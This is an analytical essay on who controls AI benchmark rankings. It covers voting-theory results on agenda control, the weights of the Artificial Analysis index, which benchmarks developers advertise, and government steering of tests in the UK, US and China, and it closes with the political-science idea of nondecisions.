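Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, take three tests. X beats Y on two of them, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. A buyer compares two of the models, keeps the one that wins more tests, and then compares it with the third. If she starts with X and Y, X wins but then loses to Z. If she starts with Y and Z, the final winner is X, and if she starts with X and Z, it is Y. The model added last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

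McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are common when policies vary in more than one way, such as spending on both schools and roads. In his model, each voter has an ideal policy and prefers options closer to it. Unless some option can survive a vote against every other, all the options belong to one cycle. A person who controls the order of votes can then lead a majority, step by step, from any policy to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and found that an agenda could end at an option that everyone liked less than some alternative.

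Political scientists disagree about how much agenda control matters in practice. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argued that it is much easier to move the outcome of a vote towards the centre of opinion than away from it. They expected plausible agendas to end near the middle.

McKelvey's theorem applies even less directly to most leaderboards, because they don't run knockout contests. An average always produces a ranking, possibly with ties. In the table above, all three models average 80, and a little extra weight on any test breaks the tie in favour of the model that does best on it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore also choose the winner, without controlling the order in which models are compared.

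### Evidence from real benchmarks

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of tasks affects a real ranking. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three or top five.

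This is good evidence that the choice of tasks can decide which model comes first, but it probably overstates the effect for models that differ more from one another. Many of the 55 were variants of one design that differed in details such as how the network normalizes its calculations. Such variants often have similar scores, so a small change to the suite can reorder them. Dehghani and colleagues also noted that an average favours well-rounded models over those that excel at one thing, which may be all that a particular user needs.

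*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the average with voting rules and reported that they were more robust than the mean. But no voting rule can remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on how a third is ranked. The win-rate example violates this condition because C and D changed the order of A and B.

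In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to suites with many tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) recounts that they found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank the models in the same order, dropping one makes no difference, but the extra tasks add little information about which model is better. Tasks that disagree add more information, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on how the suite is put together. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI tests to cover more values. The tasks in a suite that covers accuracy, privacy and fairness may well disagree more than those in a suite that covers three kinds of maths, which would give whoever sets the weights more influence over the ranking.

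*Beyond Arrow* looks for cases where the measures conflict less. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority comparisons with an odd number of measures then cannot cycle. With three models, this requires one that never comes last. X, Y and Z fail this condition because each comes last once. The paper checks for the pattern in three of HELM's measures on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Whether the pattern holds depends on the particular models and measures, so the result could change as new ones arrive.

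Duplicate tests can also skew a shortened suite. *Metritocracy* (2025) proposes ways to choose a small set of measures that represents a larger one. One of its conditions protects sufficiently large groups of measures that all place the same model near the top. If the larger set contains ten maths tests and one fairness test, this condition does little to protect fairness, and the smaller set can inherit the imbalance. The condition seems reasonable if the larger set is well balanced.

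Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied a different kind of interference. They treated each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so a developer who trains a model on a task's test data is in effect bribing a voter. They then calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They used MMLU results for 22 models, and results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult reasoning tasks. For the median model, the numbers were:

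| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is harder to rig in this way because a large gain on one task counts no more than narrowly beating every other model on it. Gordienko and colleagues also found that in both suites one model beat each of the others on a majority of tasks, so there was no cycle at the top. The result supports win rates as a defence against developers who train on the test. It is less reassuring about leaderboard operators, because win rates also depend on which other models they list.

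### How one index sets its weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite that developers and business buyers follow closely. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, nine tests make up a weighted average:

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Top model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
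| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding invented answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
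| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

None of the nine tests measures social bias, privacy or energy use. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, the suite is mainly in English, and the company reports multilingual performance separately. A model's ability in Hindi or Swahili therefore has almost no effect on its place in the main ranking. AutomationBench-AA comes closest to testing restraint, because a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while doing it.

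Six different models lead at least one test, so an index made of a single test could have any of six winners. In the full index, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Opus is four points ahead on the coding test, FrontierCode, and Astra is four points ahead on the science test, Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving ten percentage points of weight from coding to science would cut Opus's lead by 0.8 points, which could be nearly all of it. Artificial Analysis gave no reason in the October announcement for weighting coding and science equally.

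The weights of the four categories have changed several times in 2026:

| Version | Agents, later "knowledge work" | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The company gave practical reasons for most of its revisions. It removed tests that the best models had mostly mastered, added more realistic work, and increased the share of private material so that developers could not train on it. VentureBeat noted that the January version dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. That is some evidence that the company does not simply choose the tests developers would like.

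The revisions have had mixed effects on the rankings. On June 7, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, 53.8 to 51.5. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 nine days later, DeepSeek led 44 to 42. If both lists used the same settings, the new version reversed their order. Claude Opus 4.8, however, stayed about a point ahead of GPT-5.5. After a smaller update in August, which mainly replaced the models that grade answers, Artificial Analysis reported that the rankings were largely unchanged.

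Version 5 made a larger difference. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, 44. On version 5, they scored 57 and 32, so the gap grew from 9 points to 25. The new science test, which has 15% of the weight, accounts for at least 7.5 of those 25 points. Astra scored 63% on it, while no model that was already available to download scored above 13%.

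The choice of tests seems to have mattered more than the category weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 on version 5: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. These scores are uneven, and the total is 26.0. It would be 27.2 with June's category weights and 28.1 with September's. By contrast, GLM-5.3 lost 12 points when the tests changed. For anyone looking for agenda control in an index like this, the choice of tests in each category therefore deserves at least as much attention as the weights.

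### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

Romer and Rosenthal's setter is powerful because voters must choose between her offer and the status quo. Nobody has to accept an AI ranking unless a regulator or customer requires a particular test. A buyer who dislikes the Artificial Analysis weights can apply her own to the published scores, or look at a single test instead of the total. A critic can also publish a rival benchmark. Romer and Rosenthal call the lack of such alternatives "barriers to entry" and consider it the crucial feature of their model.

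A rival test is easy to publish, but model developers or outside evaluators must also run it, and buyers must notice the results. Romer and Rosenthal ended by asking whether competition among several would-be setters would bring the result back to what the median voter wants or leave some of the setter's power intact. They left the question open, but such competition may describe AI rankings better than their original model does. Private tests make cheating harder but complicate the competition. About 60% of the weight in version 5 comes from tests with private questions or answers. Outsiders can reweight only the scores that the company publishes, and they cannot inspect all the questions to see what it left out.

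Correlation between scores also limits agenda control. A model that is good at maths is often good at coding and science too, so adding another test of general skill may not change the ranking. This would help explain why the top two models kept their places in June despite new tests and weights. Close competitors can still change places, as MiMo and DeepSeek did, but adding a second coding test is unlikely to lift a weak model to the top.

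Tests of social values may behave differently, depending on how they work. Some fairness tests count correct answers to questions in a different dialect. A model that is more accurate in general will usually do better on these too, which fits the HELM team's finding that its fairness measures tracked accuracy closely. Some safety tests also track general capability. BBQ's bias score, by contrast, can separate two models with the same accuracy, so including it could change their order in a way that another accuracy test would not.

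Saving energy can conflict directly with scoring well. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs about ten times as much. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, since it also includes the developer's profit, but a model that does ten times as much computation for a better answer will generally use more electricity. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at about an eighth of the cost of Opus. If efficiency made up a tenth of the index, Sol would overtake Opus by scoring more than 27 points higher on efficiency, which is plausible given the difference in cost. Artificial Analysis publishes the costs alongside the index, so buyers can take them into account, but they don't affect which model ranks first.

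## Who chooses the tests: researchers, companies and governments

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index, but other people wrote several of the tests it uses, and each developer decides which scores to advertise. Governments can require a test or tell a public body to stop working on a subject. Some of these groups explain their choices far more openly than others.

### Researchers and their datasets

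Researchers used to compare models mainly in academic papers, on datasets that other researchers had published. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) describes these datasets as a kind of infrastructure. A widely used dataset influences how researchers frame a problem and which solutions they try first, and after a while many researchers take the dataset for granted. The paper notes that machine learning textbooks often don't discuss data at all. It also compares popular datasets to the model organisms of laboratory science, which stand in for something more complicated.

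*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use had become, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their datasets. Researchers working on the same task relied on fewer and fewer datasets over time. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions, including elite universities and large companies, accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

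This is fairly good evidence that a small group made the influential tests in that period, but we can't infer why from it. A dataset can become popular because it is good, free or the first of its kind. Twelve institutions may also employ hundreds of researchers who disagree about what is worth testing.

### What developers advertised in 2025

Developers now announce their results mainly in press releases and company blog posts. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 prominent developers mentioned when they released a model in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their 139 releases mentioned 231 different benchmarks. The study then looked up where the authors of those benchmarks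 worked:

| Authors' affiliation | All benchmarks | Published in 2025 | Used by Western developers | Used by Western developers and published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 52.3% | 64.5% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Non-profit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Industry's share is higher among the newest benchmarks, especially those that Western developers use. But the percentages are shares of authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of contributors, such as Humanity's Last Exam, can outweigh dozens of smaller ones. They also can't be read as a continuation of Koch's figures, which are based on uses in research papers.

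Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by a score that combines how many developers and how many releases mentioned each one. The 15 most popular test a narrow range of abilities:

| What they test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, MATH |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU (MMLU in translation), MMMU (questions with images) |
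| Coding | LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA |
| Following instructions | IF-Eval |

The paper labels ten of these 15 benchmarks, or two-thirds, as tests of mathematics. It reports the share as 41.7%, but that is the share of mathematics among all 24 labels, and some benchmarks have several. The label is doubtful for GPQA Diamond, which consists of questions on chemistry, physics and biology, but the other nine would still be a clear majority. Mathematics also makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of general knowledge, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

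Baack and colleagues also report that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety, such as how a model portrays race and gender or whether malicious instructions hidden in a document could take it over. This claim is slightly too strong, since their own list includes two health benchmarks in a category that covers the safety of medical answers. The omission is still striking, given how much the public debates these subjects.

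The study covers only release announcements, an important limit it acknowledges. It leaves out system cards, where developers usually report tests of safety and bias, so Anthropic's BBQ results, for example, would not appear in the data. The study therefore shows which tests developers chose to advertise, but very little about which tests they ran. The difference may not matter much to a buyer or journalist who reads only the announcement.

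### Popularity and known errors

In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were faulty. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in developers' release announcements came after that report. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality doesn't seem to affect its popularity much.

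Developers were clearly willing to go on citing the exam. But it was only about six months old when FutureHouse published its findings, and a successful new test would normally gain users over the rest of the year. It might have gained more without the criticism. The errors may also have mattered less than the 30% figure suggests. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so a 30% error rate in those subjects would affect about 5% of all questions. That could change the order of two close models, but would be unlikely to move a weak one to the top. FutureHouse's figure doesn't cover the other questions, which may also have errors.

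### One agenda or eleven

The same data are evidence that no single group sets the agenda for everybody. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in just one release. Western and Chinese developers also favoured different benchmarks. MMMU ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones.

Developers report different tests, and each seems to choose largely for itself. If a single organization controlled which tests mattered, their choices would probably be much more alike. A company therefore has a good deal of control over how its own models look, but much less over how other companies' models look. It can also decide how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test.

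The 63.2% figure exaggerates the disorder, though, because it counts every benchmark once, however often developers cite it. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and 74.5% mentioned at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Developers share a core of tests, but also cite many that hardly anyone else uses.

The eleven developers chose different tests, but apart from the health benchmarks, none of them advertised a test of bias or harm in a whole year of releases. They didn't need to coordinate this, because a release announcement is partly an advertisement, and a low score for stereotyping probably attracts fewer customers than a high score in mathematics. Developers took up other subjects quickly, so slowness doesn't explain the omission. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks in the data came out in 2025, the same year developers used them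 to promote AI agents.

Premise 2 of the argument about agenda-setting power was that a small group decides which values the tests cover. For release announcements, the evidence supports the weaker claim that several companies decide separately and reach the same result. This is close to the harm without a culprit that Branford and Kraft describe. Persuading one developer to advertise a fairness score would therefore not be enough unless its rivals felt they had to follow.

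### Tests that a developer makes or pays for

A developer has the most control when it both makes the test and reports the score. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Just over half dated from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. A company's own test can still be good. Developers know a lot about how people use their models, and if they publish the questions, other people can check them.

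A benchmark's funding is harder to see than its authorship. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI hired the mathematicians who wrote the problems. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its model on the problems.

Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and a company can pay for an honest test. The harm came from the secrecy, because people who read the o3 score could not take the funder's interest into account. The case also suggests that Baack's table may understate industry's role, because it counts authors by employer and leaves out who paid for the work.

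Companies that control how results are reported can also choose which version of a model to test. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it published results that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft quote him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model that produced it, but no customer could get a single model with all of those scores.

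Esposito and Zhang give an economic reason to expect too little investment in good tests. In their model, a benchmark whose validity is B has a value V(B) to society, but the private producer receives only a fraction of this, α. Society gains from further investment until the value of the last dollar falls to its cost:

V′(B) × (improvement per dollar) = cost

The producer stops earlier, when α times that value equals the cost. If α is 0.25, the producer stops improving the test when another dollar spent on it would still bring society four dollars of benefit.

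The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that α is less than one, which is reasonable for a public benchmark that anyone can use. Esposito and Zhang study how well a test measures ability, but their argument probably applies more strongly to neglected values. Most of the people who would benefit from a test for caste bias, for example, are not AI customers with money to spend on one. Someone else has to pay for it, so funding for outside evaluators matters.

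### The UK institute's change of name

Governments employ very few benchmark authors, but they can decide what a public testing body works on. On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

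The government's stated reason was that policymakers needed better evidence about the most serious risks. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the Technology Secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus. Some experts objected, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, among others.

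It is hard to tell how much the institute's work changed. In the press release, Kyle said the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement only put an existing exclusion on record. The institute also did not drop the subject completely, since its published BBQ result for GPT-4o mini dates from five months later.

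This is a mild form of gatekeeping, since the institute cannot stop a university from testing for bias and nothing in the announcement prevents a developer from doing so. But few outside organizations have comparable staff and access to unreleased models, so when one of them gives up a subject, there may be nobody able to take over. The government did, however, state the exclusion in a public document, so critics could object within days. They have much less to respond to when a developer leaves a test out of its announcement.

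### The US government as a customer

The US government has used its buying power to set requirements for AI models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that comply with two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is lacking. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

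The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to accuracy and gives three examples, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

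These are plausible examples of failure, and the first is a factual error. As worded, the neutrality principle would also cover a model that slanted its answers towards nationalism or free markets. But DEI is the only ideology the order names, which gives companies a strong hint about what to test first. The effect on tests like BBQ is less clear. The order objects to models that incorporate the concept of "unconscious bias", which might discourage such tests, but it also objects to discrimination by race or sex, which such tests can help to detect.

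The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the model's standing instructions, but it does not specify a benchmark. The office's director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The guidance directs vendors to measure political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

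Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their procurement policies. Exemptions include one for models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

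A company that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable period can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. For vendors that would rather not test for political bias, this threat comes close to power in Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense. A vendor that already ran such tests, as Anthropic did on political even-handedness, may only have to disclose them. A company that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore the rules, and the order states that government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

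The guidance leaves vendors considerable freedom in how they comply. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication *Lawfare*, criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness here because people disagree about what political neutrality is, so a vendor that chooses its own test can also choose the definition that suits its model. But if the government wrote the test, the party in office would be defining neutrality for companies whose models answer questions about that party.

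### Removing topics from a risk framework

A government can also influence tests by changing the guidance that organizations consult when choosing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. As of August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

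The 2023 text therefore remains in place for now. In it, NIST asks organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they map, measure and manage AI risks. This concerns both who does the testing and what they test, since a team with more varied backgrounds may think of different harms. But changing the wording won't necessarily change whom a company hires.

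The revision may not remove bias from the framework. NIST lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and doesn't mention that item in its notice about the revision. Misinformation and environmental harm are more clearly at risk of removal. The framework is voluntary, so a company could go on measuring both, but a company that uses it as a checklist may never consider a risk that is no longer on it. NIST says in the notice that the White House ordered the change, but doesn't explain why these topics should not count as risks.

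### Testing a rival's models

The US government also runs tests itself, through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost and security, and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

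This last test used what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive questions". Rates of agreement with misleading CCP talking points were fairly low: 5% of one DeepSeek model's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

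In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answer agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed the much higher score in Chinese.

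It is reasonable to test whether a chatbot repeats state propaganda, and few developers advertise such a test. But the score covers only one state, so a model that repeated every talking point of the US government could get a perfect result. Testing whether models are independent of governments in general would require similar questions about several governments, including the one that pays for the test.

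The government was open about its purpose. The White House had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as evidence that "American AI dominates". That is a good reason to check whether this purpose influenced the choice of tests.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, makes a partial check possible. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. The scores against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 show how this can happen:

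| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 63% | 46% |

An evaluator could put DeepSeek ahead by reporting only mathematics and FrontierScience, or far behind by reporting only the last three. CAISI's weighting also affects the comparison. It counts each of five domains equally, so the three mathematics tests, which favour DeepSeek, together count only as much as the single test of abstract reasoning.

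There are still reasons to trust CAISI's result. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it could not choose tests by their results. The two widest gaps are on questions that are not public, which suggests that DeepSeek's scores on public tests may partly reflect training on similar material. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding unfavorable to American companies. These reasons do not settle whether the five domains are the right ones, which is a question about values. In its 2026 evaluation, for instance, CAISI gives no narrative score and does not explain what happened to that test, which the government had considered important five months earlier.

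DeepSeek had no say in these tests because it had released the model for anyone to download, so CAISI could run it on cloud servers without asking permission. A company that keeps its model private can negotiate over what outsiders test, at least before release. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST announced a further programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds. Outsiders will therefore depend on NIST's description of what the tests cover.

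### China's list of risks

China has gone further in prescribing what tests must cover. Since August 2023, its rules have required companies offering generative AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee turned this duty into a testing procedure in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

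The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, damaging the national image and promoting terrorism. The second is discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The other three concern commercial misconduct, individual rights, and accuracy in sensitive services such as medical information.

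A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The company then tests its model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two further sets of questions test what the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system and history, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

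The procedure is partly a form of censorship, but it also makes companies test for discrimination by occupation, which BBQ leaves out. A buyer who cares about that kind of prejudice would learn more from a Chinese company's compliance tests, if she could see them, than from an American company's BBQ score.

Under this procedure, the state decides which values count, and companies write the questions. A table of authors' employers like Baack's would list these tests as industry work, with no government share. The small share of government authors in that table is therefore poor evidence that governments have little influence over AI tests.

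### Force and openness

The actors differ both in what they can impose and in how well they explain it:

| Actor | What it can decide | Who has to live with the decision | How openly it gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Which scores to advertise, and the content of tests they make | Their customers, who can look elsewhere | Reasons for omissions usually stay private |
| UK AI Security Institute | Which risks it studies | Developers that work with it, and people who rely on its results | Public statement of what it leaves out |
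| US agencies as buyers | Conditions for federal contracts | Vendors that want the contracts | Long public justification, openly political |
| CAISI | Which models to test, and on what | Any developer whose model it can obtain | Public mandate and methods, some private questions |
| Chinese regulators | Which risks every company must test for | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Public list of values, little room to dispute it |

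Chinese regulators can keep a service off the market, but their list of values is public. A developer that leaves fairness out of its announcement can't compel anyone to do anything, and it rarely has to explain the omission. An excluded group can find this omission harder to challenge than the regulators' list, because there may be no document to object to. But a published list is of limited use to people who have no safe way to oppose it.

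Countries without large AI companies or testing bodies have fewer choices. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) argues for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions should be able to design and check benchmarks that reflect its languages, laws and social risks. Indian researchers have shown the need for such benchmarks by finding stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests capture poorly. The EU used its size to negotiate a code of practice with developers, but most countries could not do the same. China's standard is a precedent for designing tests at home, but it also shows that such tests can serve a government at the expense of the people it governs. A test for caste bias would likewise depend on officials being willing to have one.

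Democratic governments are not always open either. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A week earlier, Hale (2026) had reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The allegations of corruption in that dispute are unproven. Secrecy might be justified for some details, such as test questions about weapons. It is much harder to justify for the list of subjects, because without that list nobody outside the process can tell which values the framework leaves out.

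## Nondecisions: values that never become a question

Some values are missing from AI tests even though nobody announced, or perhaps even considered, excluding them. Bachrach and Baratz called some absences of this kind "nondecisions". The idea is useful but hard to apply, since a value can also be missing because nobody cares about it or knows how to test for it.

### The 1963 definition

By Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition, a nondecision occurs when a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the power relations among its groups or the instruments of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. Such a grievance is a latent issue, meaning it exists but nobody has put it forward as a demand.

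A nondecision is different from a decision not to act. A committee that debates a test for caste bias and votes against it has made a decision, and so has a committee that postpones the vote. In a nondecision, the proposal never reaches the committee, and the "mobilization of bias" can keep it out without the members doing anything.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that every form of political organization favours some conflicts and suppresses others. The social theorist Steven Lukes quotes his summary: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out" (Lukes (1974), in *Power*). A rule can have this effect even if its makers did not intend it. For example, a leaderboard that accepts only tests a computer can mark will include mathematics problems much more easily than conversations with distressed patients, even if its operator cares more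 about the patients.

Bachrach and Baratz's example comes from *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958), in which the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied a town they called Springdale. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that most of its leaders were not professionals. Under a tradition of unanimity, even a reform that most people liked might not be worth raising.

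The administrators decided not to voice their grievances, but Bachrach and Baratz point out that nobody else had decided anything about those grievances. The administrators were responding to what the town's leaders could do to them, and often did, even if the leaders were unaware of the effect.

Springdale's leaders did not always control the agenda, however. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, noted that the town also had a Community Club that prodded the village board to act. When a measure had enough support, the board gave way for fear that its supporters would run rival candidates. In those cases it was the officials who anticipated a reaction and changed their behaviour.

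Bachrach and Baratz accept that nobody can see a nondecision, but they argue that a researcher can still find the latent issue and the rules that keep it off the agenda. Some latent issues reach the agenda anyway, as Black Americans' demands did in the South. Opponents then have to use the rules openly and deliberately, which produces ordinary decisions that researchers can study. If a neglected value reached a benchmark committee's agenda, the objections raised against it would be good evidence of what had kept it out before.

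### The broader definition of 1970

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a latent or open challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. They wrote that people in charge can stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, block it before it reaches the body that would decide on it, or ruin it while carrying it out. A lab would be doing the last of these if it agreed to a privacy test and then ran so few questions that the score was meaningless.

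Lukes explains the change as a response to critics, who had objected that researchers can't verify a non-event, such as someone keeping quiet because she expects a bad reaction. If every nondecision is itself a decision, researchers have something to observe. But this gives up much of the original idea, since in Springdale only the people with grievances had decided anything about them.

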